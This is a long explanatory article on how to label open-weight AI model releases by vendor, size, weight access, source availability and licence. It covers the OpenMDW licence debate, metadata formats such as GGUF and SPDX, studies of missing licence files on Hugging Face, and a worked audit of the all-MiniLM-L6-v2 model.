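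A training program computes weights, so nobody writes them in that way. Dolan told TechTarget that the resulting file "just looks like a stream of data", and he concludes that it contains no copyrightable works. RedMonk says only that the law isn't settled, and that this is why AI companies object to distillation as a breach of their terms of service and not as copyright infringement. Those objections are weaker evidence about weights than they seem, because distillation copies a model's answers and not its weights. Whether copyright protects the answers is a separate question.

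If copyright doesn't cover weights, a vendor could still rely on contract law, but a contract binds only people who agreed to it. Meta's consent form for Llama would help to prove that anyone who downloaded the files from Meta had agreed, but someone who got a copy from another website may have agreed to nothing. A copyleft licence on weights would have the same weakness, since the duty to share modified versions also rests on copyright. A permissive licence would be affected least, because it mainly gives permission, which users wouldn't need.

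RedMonk goes further and argues that if weights aren't covered by copyright, vendors can't use open source licences for them at all. This seems too strong, because the code and documentation in a release would still be under copyright, and a licence on the weights would at least be a public promise not to sue.

A company would be unwise to ignore a revenue threshold in the hope that a court will find it unenforceable. Other rights may protect the files, including the database right that exists in some countries, and a lawsuit is expensive even for the winner. The label should record the licence the vendor chose and leave its enforceability to lawyers.

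### OpenMDW, a licence for model releases

The Linux Foundation drafted the OpenMDW licence (Open Model, Data and Weights) partly because of this uncertainty. According to Dolan, it also did so because researchers who wanted to follow the Model Openness Framework couldn't work out which licence to put on which part and wanted one that covered everything. The foundation released version 1.0 with the PyTorch Foundation in 2025, and version 1.1 on 28 May 2026.

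| | MIT | Apache 2.0 | OpenMDW 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Software and its documentation | Software and its documentation | Models with their data, documents and software |
| Rights it names | None individually | Copyright and patent | Copyright, patent, database and trade secret |
| Duties when passing copies on | Keep the licence and copyright notice | Also pass on any NOTICE file and mark changed files | Keep the licence and notices of origin |
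| Effect of suing over the material | No clause | A patent suit ends the patent rights | A patent or copyright suit ends all rights |
| The model's outputs | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | No restrictions |

OpenMDW names several kinds of right, so users have permission whichever of them turns out to protect weights. It also has a clause on outputs, which software licences did not need to address. For example, a company may train another model on the answers from an OpenMDW model, which the Grok 2 licence mostly forbids.

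OpenMDW covers only what the vendor chooses to publish. PyTorch's *The Open Source Legacy and AI's Licensing Challenge* explains that vendors don't have to include every component, and that material in the same release under another licence keeps that licence. So "OpenMDW" in the licence field is not evidence that the training code or data are available.

When version 1.1 came out, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that NVIDIA would use it for future releases in its Cosmos, Isaac GR00T, Ising and Nemotron families. NVIDIA had previously written its own licence terms, and Dolan thinks the company wanted to stop answering questions about them. By August, 19 NVIDIA models had the new licence. *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (2026), a post on the project's blog, counted 48 groups of models from 12 groups of publishers by the end of that month, which is a respectable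 start but a tiny share of the models on Hugging Face.

Dolan submitted version 1.1 to the Open Source Initiative for approval on 13 August 2026. The ModelGo licences came earlier, and the minutes of the Initiative's *2025-12-19 Board Meeting* (2025) record them as the first "serious" open source AI licence it had received. Dolan, however, wrote during the review that he knew of no earlier submission of a licence for AI models.

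Most of the objections to OpenMDW concern its clause on lawsuits. Version 1.0 ended a user's rights only for patent suits, and the only substantive change in version 1.1 was to add copyright suits. For example, if a newspaper built its archive search on an OpenMDW model, found that the model reproduced its articles, and sued the developer claiming that the model infringed its copyright, it would lose the right to use the model. Fontana told TechTarget that some people in open source would think this went too far, given their worries about companies training on open source code without respecting its terms. The activist Schultz (2026), in *For Approval*, called the licence "effectively just an amnesty" for large-scale infringement by model makers.

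Fontana also objected that the licence doesn't make clear what "Model Materials" covers. If the term means one release, a lawsuit would end the newspaper's licence to one model, but if it means everything the developer ever publishes under OpenMDW, the newspaper could lose its licence to all of it. He suggested that the developer list the contents of each release.

The lawyer Chestek (2026), in *For Approval*, raised a different problem. The licence makes users solely responsible for clearing other people's rights in the model, and it grants permission only to users who comply with its terms. Nobody can clear the rights to every text in a huge training set, so on her reading every user risks breaking the licence and could lose a business "at the licensor's whim". Dolan replied in *For Approval* that the passage only allocates risk, and offered to explain this in the project's FAQ. Chestek's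 point still seems sound to the extent that a company's lawyers will read the licence itself, and Dolan acknowledged that models already released would keep their original licence text.

The main defence in the thread is that other model licences are worse. According to a message in *For Approval*, NVIDIA's earlier licence also ended after a copyright or patent suit, and Llama's ends after any intellectual property claim, even one about outputs. The change in version 1.1 thus brought OpenMDW into line with the licence that NVIDIA was leaving. But the message also acknowledges that users who want to keep the right to sue can choose a model under Apache 2.0 or MIT. The Initiative has already approved both licences, so they are the natural comparison. Fontana sees no compelling reason to prefer OpenMDW to Apache 2.0.

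The Open Source Initiative (OSI) had not decided whether to approve OpenMDW-1.1 by 3 September 2026, when RedMonk reported more than 90 messages in the discussion and thought the objections might cause the application to fail. *For Approval* (Villa, 2026) quotes a message from McCoy Smith, an OSI board member, explaining that the OSI tests AI licences against both its Open Source Definition and its Open Source AI Definition. Unless the OSI announces its approval, a label should describe the licence as "OpenMDW-1.1, permissive terms, not OSI-approved", with the date of the check.

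### How uploaders fill in the field

In spring 2026 RedMonk scanned about 2.9 million models on Hugging Face and found that almost 70% had no stated licence. Apache 2.0 was the most common licence, with about 2.5 times as many models as MIT, and the OpenRAIL family came third. More than two thirds of the models with a licence used one approved by the Open Source Initiative. That is roughly a fifth of all models on the site.

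In October 2025, Toscano presented a study of about 20,000 models whose name or description contained the word "open". Nearly 60% had no licence, which means their uploaders gave no legal permission to use them. About 23% had Apache 2.0 and about 5% had MIT. Toscano thought his sample was about a tenth of the models on Hugging Face, but RedMonk's total a few months later suggests that it was closer to a hundredth. The sample isn't random either, since a search for "open" also finds models that have nothing to do with openness.

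Neither survey measures how often people use unlicensed models. Both give an abandoned test upload the same weight as Qwen3.8-27B, so unlicensed models could make up a far smaller share of downloads than of models. RedMonk notes that GitHub, the main site for sharing code, also reported for years that most of its projects had no licence.

Creative Commons licences, which were designed for works such as texts and photographs, covered about 3% of Toscano's sample. Creative Commons advises against using them for software because they don't deal with source code. They are a good choice for a model card and often for a dataset. Using them for weights is less clearly a mistake, because weights are neither prose nor software, but any code in the release needs a software licence. "Creative Commons" is also too vague for a label, because its licences differ on commercial use. Toscano's sample had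 229 models under CC BY 4.0, which allows it, and 222 under CC BY-NC 4.0, which doesn't.

Toscano also collected about 2,000 models from leading companies, and these rarely lacked a licence. Of Alibaba's 362 Qwen models, 236 were under Apache 2.0. None of Meta's 70 models had an approved open source licence. The companies tended to put custom licences on their largest models and standard ones on smaller or older models, as Alibaba later did with the two Qwen 3.8 models. Custom terms are therefore most common on the models that get the most attention.

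Toscano suggests that Hugging Face could require uploaders to choose a licence and then validate the choice. Validation would be the difficult part. RedMonk found Apache-licensed models whose makers had trained them using Llama, although nobody can grant rights they don't have. If a compulsory menu led a hurried uploader to pick "Apache-2.0" for such a model, the licence field would be wrong instead of empty.

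## Writing out the complete label

A complete label lists the five entries side by side. The table gives the labels for the example releases as of 5 December 2026. Qwen 3.8 has two rows because its models have different licences.

| Release | Vendor | Size | Weight access | Source availability | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic; base model not stated | Not disclosed by Anthropic | API | None released | No licence to the weights; customers accept Anthropic's terms |
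| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI; base model not stated | 2.8T total, 104B active; 1.56 TB | Free download since July 2026 | Technical report, communication library, agent tools; training code and data not listed | Custom (Kimi K3 License): agreement needed for larger sellers of model access; name display for large products; internal use exempt |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba; base model not stated | 27B, all active | Free download since 14 August 2026 | Weights and configuration files only | Apache-2.0 |
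| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | Alibaba; base model not stated | 2.4T total, 95B active | Free download since August 2026 | Weights and configuration files only | Custom: agreement needed for larger hosts and coding assistants; credit for large products |
| Olmicro | Ai2; no base model | 275M, 450M, 810M, 1.4B and 2.7B | Free download since 30 November 2026 | Training code, data, logs and 1,707 checkpoints; code for further training not released | Apache-2.0 |

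Kimi K3's active count comes from NVIDIA's published copy of its model card. *Olmicro* states the licence for Olmicro, which puts the release under the top G7 label if the training data also have an open licence.

A word or two is enough in every row only for weight access. Custom licences need their conditions written out, and source availability needs more than one word. Even for the Qwen models, "none" would be inaccurate because the configuration files are available.

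Anthropic's undisclosed model size is the obvious gap in the labels, but their omission of base models may matter more. Ai2 published the code and data for training all five Olmicro sizes from scratch, which is evidence that they have no base model. Qwen lists pre-training among the stages of the 2.4T model, which strongly suggests that Alibaba didn't start from someone else's weights, though it would be better to state this. There is no particular reason to suspect a hidden base model in any of these releases, but Composer 2 had one that Cursor's customers had no reason to suspect.

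Vendor, size, access, source and licence describe a model without identifying it, so the table also needs a column that does. Each label needs a heading with the model's exact name, its version and the date of the entries.

### A label that software can read

A company with hundreds of models will want to use software to find, say, every model with a custom licence, so the label for Kimi K3 below is in YAML. YAML is a plain-text notation in which each line pairs a name (the key) with a value, and indentation groups the lines.

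```yaml
license: other
license_name: kimi-k3
license_link: LICENSE

release_label:
  model: moonshotai/Kimi-K3
  version: "K3"
  as_of: 2026-12-05
  vendor:
    developer: Moonshot AI
    base_model: not-stated
  size:
    total_parameters: 2800000000000
    active_parameters: 104000000000
    file_size_gb: 1560
  weight_access:
    status: free-download
    since: 2026-07
  source_availability:
    training_code: not-listed
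    training_data: not-listed
    also_released:
      - technical report
      - communication library
      - agent tools
  license:
    id: LicenseRef-Kimi-K3
    type: custom
    conditions:
      - "Model-as-a-service businesses with group revenue over
        $20M in any 12 months need an agreement before commercial use"
      - "Products with over 100M monthly users or $20M monthly
        revenue must display 'Kimi K3'"
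    exemptions:
      - internal use
      - use through Moonshot AI or its certified partners
```

The first three lines follow Hugging Face's convention for custom licences. The *model card* documentation for Striveworks' platform, which imports such cards, uses the same convention. The block under `release_label` is new. Its separate name keeps it from clashing with existing keys, and software that doesn't recognise it should be able to skip it. HfHub, a programming library that reads these cards, has an `extra` slot that seems meant for such additions.

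### What the existing formats lack

Vendors shouldn't invent a key where a good one exists, and several formats already attach facts to models:

- Hugging Face metadata is a block of YAML at the top of the model card.
- GGUF is a file format that packs a model and its description into a form that loads quickly on ordinary computers.
- ModelPack is a specification for packaging models in the way that data centres already package other software. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) accepted it in May 2025 at the "Sandbox" level, its entry stage, according to CNCF's *ModelPack*.
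- SPDX, which also runs the licence list, and CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP, are formats for software inventories, which list the components of a product. Both now cover AI models.

| Format | Vendor | Size | Weight access | Source availability | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face metadata | `base_model`, but no key for the developer | No key | No key | `datasets`; no key for training code | `license`, `license_name`, `license_link` |
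| GGUF | `general.author`, `general.organization`, `general.base_model.*` | `general.size_label` | No key | `general.datasets`; no key for training code | `general.license`, with `.name` and `.link` |
| ModelPack | `authors`, `vendor`; no key for the base model | `paramSize` | No key | `sourceURL`, `datasetsURL` | `licenses` |
| SPDX 3.0.1 | Creator, supplier and distributor | No key for the count | No key | `informationAboutTraining`, as free text | `hasDeclaredLicense`, `hasConcludedLicense` |
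| CycloneDX | `supplier`, `manufacturer` | No key for the count | No key | `datasets` in the model card | `licenses` |

None of the formats has a field for weight access. This makes sense for GGUF, since anyone who can read the file already has the weights. But someone who finds a model in an inventory needs the field to know where the next copy will come from.

Hugging Face's gap in the vendor field is partly due to vendor details being in the model card's text and not its metadata. The *Annotated Model Card Template* has separate entries for "Developed by" and "Shared by", which match the developer and publisher on a release label. People can read these entries more easily than software can. In *Authorship Metadata support added to converter script*, mofosyne was trying to fill in GGUF files automatically and saw no consistent way to get the author's name or organisation out of model cards.

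SPDX and CycloneDX have no dedicated field for a parameter count, so a vendor has to use a custom entry. nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, a University of Notre Dame reference page, lists a `hyperparameter` property that takes pairs of names and values, so a vendor could record the count there under a name of its choice. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI ML BOM* has a chapter on custom properties, which would also hold the count. Two vendors would probably choose different names, and then no program could compare their models by parameter count.

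Some keys also mean something other than what their names suggest. In Docker's *modelpack* (2026), which implements the ModelPack format, `vendor` means whoever distributes the model, and the developer goes under `authors`. ModelPack's `sourceURL` links to the code for building the model, while GGUF's `general.source.url` links to the home page of the model that somebody converted. CycloneDX's `modelParameters` covers the task, the architecture and the datasets, but not the parameter count.

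These definitions lead to different records for the same model. Suppose a volunteer compresses Rakuten AI 3.0 and uploads the result. In GGUF, the volunteer goes under `general.quantized_by`, Rakuten under `general.organization` and DeepSeek under `general.base_model.0.organization`, which together cover everything the vendor field requires. In ModelPack, the volunteer goes under `vendor` and Rakuten under `authors`, but there is no key for DeepSeek.

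GGUF comes closest to the full label, but like the other formats it has no place for licence conditions except free-text descriptions. ggml's *gguf.md*, the GGUF specification, allows only an SPDX expression in `general.license`, so a file can at best link to Kimi K3's revenue threshold. The specification does let communities add keys under their own prefix, and widely used ones may become standard. A vendor can therefore write `release_label.weight_access` into a GGUF file today.

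### Fixed values or free text

Fixed values work well for facts that readers will sort or filter by. The five levels of weight access and the six types of licence can each be a closed list, and licence names should be SPDX identifiers. Striveworks' platform checks each licence value against its own catalogue, which catches spelling mistakes that a free-text field would allow.

A closed list of values needs an "other" option, or vendors will pick the nearest wrong value. Hugging Face's `license: other` works well because a name and a link follow it. "Partial" would be a bad value for source availability because it would fit both Olmicro, which is missing the code for further training, and Kimi K3, which came with a technical report and tools but no listed training code or data. It's better to give each part of the release its own status and put the description in free text.

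Sizes should be plain numbers. GGUF's size label allows forms such as "8x7B", which can mislead readers about the total, as with Rakuten AI 2.0. ModelPack's `paramSize` is a single string such as "8b", with no separate key for active parameters.

The list also needs several ways of marking a gap. The GGUF specification tells readers to treat a missing key as unknown, which is sensible for software but too vague for a label. Four values cover most cases:

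- `none`, when the vendor has confirmed that there is nothing to list, such as a base model;
- `not-disclosed`, when the fact must exist but the vendor hasn't published it, such as Fable 5.2's size;
- `not-listed` or `not-stated`, when the writer looked through the release and found no mention;
- `not-applicable`, when the question doesn't arise, such as a weights licence for a model nobody can download.

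### One label for each set of weights

Moonshot AI has released a successor to Kimi K3. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release on 5 November. The new model has the same vendor and the same 2.8 trillion parameters, and the company also calls it "open-weight" on its product site, Kimi. But the licence tag on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page is "kimi-k3.1-pro", so a buyer can't assume that the K3 conditions still apply. A single label for "the Kimi K3 family" could therefore give the wrong licence.

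The practical unit for a label is a set of weights that people download and run as one model. Labelling every file would be too detailed, because large models come in many pieces that are useless alone, and nobody needs 1,707 labels for Olmicro's checkpoints. Olmicro would get five labels that differ only in size, and Ai2 could generate them from one template. SPDX can describe packages, single files and portions of files, which helps when parts of one release have different licences.

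A hosted service needs its own label even when it uses the same weights as a downloadable model. Qwen3.8-Max accepts images, has built-in tools and lets users switch off its reasoning, while the downloadable 2.4T model has none of these features. The service's label would list "API" under weight access and Alibaba's service terms under licence.

Compressed versions of a model need new labels too, since the publisher, precision and file size may differ from the original's. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* advises uploaders to consider putting them in a separate repository and linking to the original through `base_model`.

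### Keeping the label with the files

A label on the model card is easy to find and correct, but it is lost when someone copies only the weights. A label inside the weights file is copied with the file, but it can be changed or removed. Debian's *gguf-new-metadata* documents a tool that writes a new GGUF file with changed or deleted metadata entries. The tool can be used to fix a wrong name, but also to delete the developer's name.

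Packaging tools lose information without anyone intending it. Docker's command for packaging a model takes the licence file as an option with no default, so anyone who packages a bare weights file and forgets the option leaves the licence out. When Docker's software converts a ModelPack description to Docker's own format, it keeps the common fields and drops the extended ones. CNCF explains that ModelPack stores the licence in a documentation bundle, which may also hold the model card, while Docker's format has a dedicated slot for the licence.

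Changing the licence in a label can mislead readers more than omitting it. NVIDIA's page for Kimi K3 names the NVIDIA Open Model Agreement as the terms for using the model and adds "Modified MIT" as further information, although Moonshot AI's own licence file is the Kimi K3 License. NVIDIA may have an arrangement with Moonshot AI that makes its terms correct for its trial service, but someone who read that page and then downloaded the weights from Hugging Face would be wrong about the licence.

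No single location for the label is reliable in every case, so a vendor should keep a master copy at a permanent address that it controls and put duplicates in the model card and the weights file. Each duplicate should include the master copy's address and the hash of the original weights, so that a reader can find the vendor's version and check whether it describes the same files. Anyone who compresses the model should record the hash of the original weights as the parent model's hash.

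The licence files are also a good place for a line giving the developer, the model's name and the address of the master copy. The Kimi K3 License requires people to include its notice in all copies, and Apache 2.0 requires them to pass on a NOTICE file, but neither requires them to keep the model card, so the line would reach some places that the card doesn't. Careless uploaders will drop the licence files too, so this only helps with people who follow the rules.

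### When the licence changes

Changing a licence doesn't change the weights, and people who downloaded the model earlier can usually keep using it under the old terms, unless those terms allowed the vendor to withdraw them, as Grok 2's do. If the vendor simply replaced the licence line, the label would be wrong for all of them. It should add a dated entry and keep the old one. If Alibaba, hypothetically, moved the 2.4T model to Apache 2.0 in February 2027, the label would include:

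```yaml
license_history:
  - id: LicenseRef-Qwen3.8-Max
    from: 2026-08
  - id: Apache-2.0
    from: 2027-02-01
    weights_changed: false
```

A history like this would have helped with Rakuten AI 3.0, whose licence files changed after the criticism about DeepSeek. A user who downloaded the model in its first days has a copy without DeepSeek's copyright notice, and Rakuten's current files include no note that the earlier ones lacked it.

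The same method works for other facts about unchanged weights, such as Ai2 releasing the missing Olmicro code. A correction should be marked as one, because fixing a label that said Apache when the licence was always MIT has different consequences from granting new rights. If the weights change, the vendor should issue a new label with a new version number and leave the old label in place.

A label needs an explicit version number. GGUF's naming rules treat a file without one as v1.0, the first public release, so an updated model whose vendor forgot the number would be mistaken for the original. A link to an announcement can't replace the version number, because the page may change. Ai2 announced Olmo 3.1 in December 2025 in a note at the top of its *Olmo 3* page from the month before, so old links to Olmo 3 now lead to text about both versions. ModelPack has a `revision` key for the identifier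 that a code repository gives to each saved state. A release label should record that identifier next to the version, since it points to the exact files even after the vendor has edited everything around them.

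## Checking a label against the release

Anyone can check most of a release label, because the model's files and the pages for its base model and datasets are usually public. The first three checks below cover whether people may use the model, and the last covers what the release gives them.

1. Does the repository contain the licence files?
2. Does the licence on the label match the text in those files?
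3. Do the licences of the base model and the training data allow it?
4. Are the promised parts actually there?

### Looking for the licence files

People who pass on a model under a permissive licence have to include the licence text and the copyright notice, which names the owner. That is hard to do if the publisher didn't supply them, and most publishers on Hugging Face don't.

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, measured how common this is. They built chains, each of which connects a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application that uses the model. They started with the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025 and narrowed them down in stages:

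- They kept models with at least one "like" and added the base models behind them.
- They collected the names of training datasets from the models' metadata and matched 10,193 of 12,514 names to datasets on the site.
- They searched GitHub for Python files containing each model's full name. A name might appear only in a comment, so they analysed the code to confirm that it really loaded the model.
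- They removed applications that nobody had starred, and any chain with a missing link.

This left 124,278 chains, made up of 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications. In 28,724 of the chains, the dataset, model and application all had an MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause label. For these, the researchers ran ScanCode on the README and any file whose name suggested legal content. ScanCode compares text with an index of more than 32,000 licences and variants. The researchers counted a licence text as present if at least 90% of it matched.

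| Permissively labelled | Number | Licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

95.8% of the models lacked the text of the licence named on their label. Large organisations did no better. Among 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most followed verified organisations, seven had both the text and a notice. None of the 133 from Meta or the 116 from Google had the licence text. Ai2, which publishes far more than most developers, had both for three of 79.

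Filename searches can miss licences, so the researchers also scanned every file in a sample of 1,089 repositories. The full scan showed that the filename search had completely missed the licences of only eight of 364 models, too few to explain the result.

Jewitt and colleagues call a permissive label without the licence files "permissive washing". The website's design is a more likely cause than intent, despite the name. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* asks publishers to put a licence tag in the model card's metadata but doesn't ask for a licence file, while GitHub projects conventionally keep one in the main folder. The researchers offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and the gap between 3.2% of models and 74.2% of applications fits it.

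They also tested whether people keep existing copyright notices. Of 58 links from a dataset with complete licence files to a model, 16 (27.59%) preserved the dataset's notice. Of 2,104 links from such a model to an application, 121 (5.75%) preserved the model's notice. The search ignored punctuation and capital letters but would have missed a reworded notice.

The 5.75% figure probably overstates how many developers break a licence. The researchers found applications by looking for code that loads a model by name, and such code often downloads the weights from Hugging Face at run time. The duty to keep notices applies to distribution, and a GitHub project like that doesn't contain a copy of the model, so its developer may not be distributing one. The figure is more worrying for products with the weights built in, but the audit doesn't count the two groups separately.

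### Whether a missing file voids the permission

Jewitt and colleagues, who note that they aren't lawyers, argue that permission to reuse a work comes from the licence text. Without that text, they write, the licence may not cover reuse, and copyright would then forbid anyone but the owner to copy the work.

The argument seems too strong for people who only run the model. An owner doesn't break their own licence by forgetting a file, and an "apache-2.0" tag on the owner's page is a public statement of permission that they would struggle to disown. Uploaders also agree to Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022), under which anyone who makes a repository public gives every user a perpetual licence to use, copy, distribute and modify its contents "through our Services and functionalities". That phrase may cover only use on the site itself, but the clause still makes it hard to argue that users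 have no permission at all, even for a model without a licence tag.

The risk is greater for people who pass copies on. The researchers cite *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 American case in which the court treated open source conditions as enforceable under copyright, and a 2024 case in which a French appeal court ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay substantial damages for breaking the GPL. Both defendants had distributed software without meeting its conditions, but neither case concerned someone whose supplier had left out the file.

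Volunteers who package software for Linux have dealt with missing licence texts for years. Under Fedora's *Licensing Guidelines*, packagers who find no licence text should ask the original developers to add it. If the developers don't respond, packagers may include what they believe the text to be, according to the rule as Trande, a Fedora contributor, quoted it in a package review. A company that builds an Apache-labelled model into a product can do the same if the licence text is missing, because the Apache text is standard.

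The copyright notice is harder to supply. Google's bert-base-uncased, a widely used language model, comes with the licence text but doesn't name a copyright holder, and a redistributor shouldn't guess who it is. Even a complete set of files wouldn't help if the uploader had no right to license the model.

A label should record a missing licence file as a defect, but the omission rarely makes a model unusable. The entry could be "Apache-2.0 (tag only; no licence text in repository)". Qwen3.8-27B doesn't need the qualification because its repository includes the licence file.

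### Comparing the tag with the text

If there is a licence file, the next step is to compare it with the tag. Some tags are too vague to compare. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found repositories that list a licence without its version, which makes the terms ambiguous.

The forum thread *Llama 3.1 licence not allowed in hub upload?* lists plain "gpl" and plain "cc" among the licence values Hugging Face accepts.

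Software can quickly compare a licence with standard texts, but a high match doesn't show that the licence is unmodified. A program that measured only how much of the MIT text was present would report a nearly perfect match for Kimi K2's modified MIT licence. ScanCode's index has an entry for that licence, but it can't have one for a variant that a vendor has only just written. Somebody should therefore read any text beyond the standard wording.

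The vendor may also have published conditions elsewhere. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) points out that Qwen has a usage policy that its model cards don't mention, though most of its models have an Apache 2.0 licence. Apache 2.0 allows use for any purpose, so it's unclear whether the policy binds anyone who downloads the weights. A label writer can add "separate usage policy exists" without deciding whether the policy is binding.

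### Tracing the base model and the data

Most licence conflicts start with the material that the developer used. The base model is easier to check than the training data, since 29.6% of models on Hugging Face declare a base model and only 7.1% declare any training data. A developer can usually put a GPL licence on a model derived from an MIT-licensed one, but can't put an MIT licence on a model derived from a GPL-licensed one, because the GPL is copyleft. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which covers two million models, reports that licences tend to change in the riskier direction, from the restrictive terms of families such as Llama and Gemma to permissive or copyleft ones.

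For datasets, the best evidence comes from a second study by the same team, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, July 2026). The team started with 294,012 chains. They removed those in which no application used the model directly and those with a licence name they couldn't classify, which left 232,270. They then sorted the licences into seven categories and followed them from dataset to application.

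In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three parts had no declared licence. But the researchers treated the tag "other" as undeclared, and vendors with custom licences use that tag. Kimi K3 would count as having no declared licence, although its terms are in a file next to the weights. The 62.3% also includes chains in which the model has a declared licence and only the application lacks one. A more useful figure is the 91,067 chains, or 39%, in which a part without a declared licence led to a part with a definite one, which the researchers call "license laundering".

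The top 10% of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which an unlicensed dataset led to a licensed model. ImageNet-1K, a collection of labelled pictures, was used in 243 models and 1,709 applications. Much of the uncertainty would disappear if the owners of a few dozen such datasets stated their terms, though some owners may not hold the necessary rights.

In the other 87,639 chains, every part had a declared licence. Permissive terms survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, while each more demanding category survived in under 7%. Creative Commons ShareAlike and similar licences, which require adapted versions to keep the same terms, survived in 739 of 15,678 cases. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has a licence that forbids certain uses, and 314 of its 321 applications with a known licence dropped it.

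The contrast between 95.1% and 7% is less damning than it looks. The team's earlier study, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), found that 91.1% of the application licences in its chains were permissive. If developers had chosen licences without looking at the model or its data, permissive terms would still have "survived" about nine times in ten. An MIT licence on an application also covers the developer's own code, not the model. The more important check is whether the application includes the model's terms where those terms require it.

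The conflict rate in the 2025 study also depended heavily on the choice of rules. Under the team's own rules, 35.5% of links between a model and an application were in conflict, compared with 3.2% under the rules of the European Commission's licensing tool and 1.1% under those of an earlier academic study. Permissively licensed applications using a model with an AI-specific licence, such as OpenRAIL, accounted for 84.9% of the team's conflicts. Without them, the rate would be about 5%. The claim that "a third of applications violate their model's licence" therefore depends mostly on counting that pattern as a conflict.

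### A worked case: all-MiniLM-L6-v2

The model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 turns a sentence into a list of 384 numbers, so that software can find sentences with similar meanings. It is small and labelled Apache 2.0, and Jewitt and colleagues counted 1,656 applications on GitHub that use it.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Licence files | None; Apache 2.0 appears only as a tag |
| Tag against text | No text to compare |
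| Base model | MiniLM-L6-H384-uncased, whose own licence needs checking |
| Datasets | 21 declared: nine with no licence, three under ShareAlike terms, nine others |
| Promised parts | Training script and data settings are present |

An older copy of the file list on Hugging Face's *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* page shows no licence file, and the February audit found that the repository lacked the licence text. Hugging Face lists 21 datasets for the model, including MS MARCO, a set of search queries from Microsoft. In *The model has apache-2.0 license tag*, a discussion of a different Apache-labelled model, TheBurgmaster quoted Microsoft's statement that MS MARCO is for "non-commercial research purposes only". The uploader replied that the model probably couldn't be used commercially and that the licence might have to change. That is one uploader's opinion, not a legal ruling, but MiniLM's users face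 the same question about commercial use.

The 21 tags also leave out most of the training data listed in the model card. Of the roughly 1.17 billion sentence pairs in the card's table, 726 million (62%) come from Reddit comments, which have no tag. Two smaller sources, COCO image captions and SQuAD2.0, are untagged too.

Reddit's share of the pairs used in training may differ from 62%. The developers trained the model for 100,000 steps with 1,024 pairs in each, so it trained on about 102 million pairs, under 9% of the total. They drew from each source with a set probability. The data settings file lists these probabilities, so readers can calculate the true share, which is a good reason to publish such files.

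MiniLM also shows how much a single popular model can add to the chain counts. If each combination of dataset and application counts as a chain, MiniLM could account for 21 × 1,656 = 34,776 chains, about 15% of the July total.

A company that uses MiniLM to search its own documents probably runs little risk, because the model outputs numbers and can't reproduce the Reddit comments it was trained on. A company that sells a product containing the weights should add the Apache licence text, and its lawyers may want to know about the nine unlicensed datasets.

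### Whether a dataset's licence binds the model

"License laundering" implies that a dataset's licence terms should also apply to a model trained on it, but the law on this is unsettled. A ShareAlike condition applies to the model only if the developer needed the licence's permission to train on the data and the weights count as an adaptation of the data. The developer didn't need permission if training is fair use, an exception in American copyright law. A non-commercial condition requires only that the developer needed permission, since it limits use of the data itself.

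American courts have disagreed on the first point. The February audit cites two 2025 rulings. One rejected fair use for Ross Intelligence, whose legal research product competed with the source of its training data, and the other mostly accepted it for Meta. On the second point, the researchers cite legal scholarship but no court decision.

Jewitt and colleagues give Books3, a dataset of 196,640 pirated books that circulated under an MIT label, as an example of licence laundering. The label gave no rights to the books, because whoever applied it didn't own them. In the related case against Anthropic, the court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies wasn't, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Jewitt and colleagues conclude that downstream applications inherit a risk of takedown or relicensing. That is possible, but in this case the company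 that had copied the books paid, not its customers.

Both 2026 studies have other limits. The researchers relied on tags that uploaders typed in, so a wrong tag gives a wrong result. They could follow only the 7.1% of models that declare their data, and the developers of those models may be more careful than average or more exposed. They also left out models without likes and applications without stars, so the results describe popular projects. These limits weaken any claim about how many people are breaking the law, but they don't undermine the finding that licence files are missing, which anyone can check by opening a repository.

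### Looking for the promised parts

Last, the label writer opens each item listed in the source availability field. A folder called "training" may contain only a script for customers who want to fine-tune the model. The Model Openness Tool can't detect this, because it relies on what the submitter enters.

According to MiniLM's card, the full training script is available, and the repository does contain a 13.2 kB script and a 39.3 kB file of data settings. The next step would be to run the script for a few minutes on a small sample, since it may depend on unpublished files. Hugging Face's checklist recommends that publishers test their code examples in a clean environment after release, and the same test works for training code.

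You can check a label's size field against the release's file sizes. MiniLM's main weights file is 90.9 MB, which at 32 bits per parameter is about 22.7 million parameters (90.9 × 8 ÷ 32). If a label gave a very different number, either the precision or the count would be wrong.

### Who can check, and with what tools

The publisher can check a label most easily, because only the developer knows for certain what went into the model. The *ModelGo License* instructions from the National University of Singapore (NUS) sensibly have publishers put the licence file in the repository before declaring it in the model card. But a publisher who left out an awkward dataset is unlikely to report it.

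The hosting site is better placed to compare releases. Hugging Face already has the licence tags of models, base models and datasets in one database, so it could display a dataset's licence next to the model's. It can't do this for data that nobody declared. An outside auditor can read the model card as well as the tags, which the Reddit example requires, but has time for only a few models.

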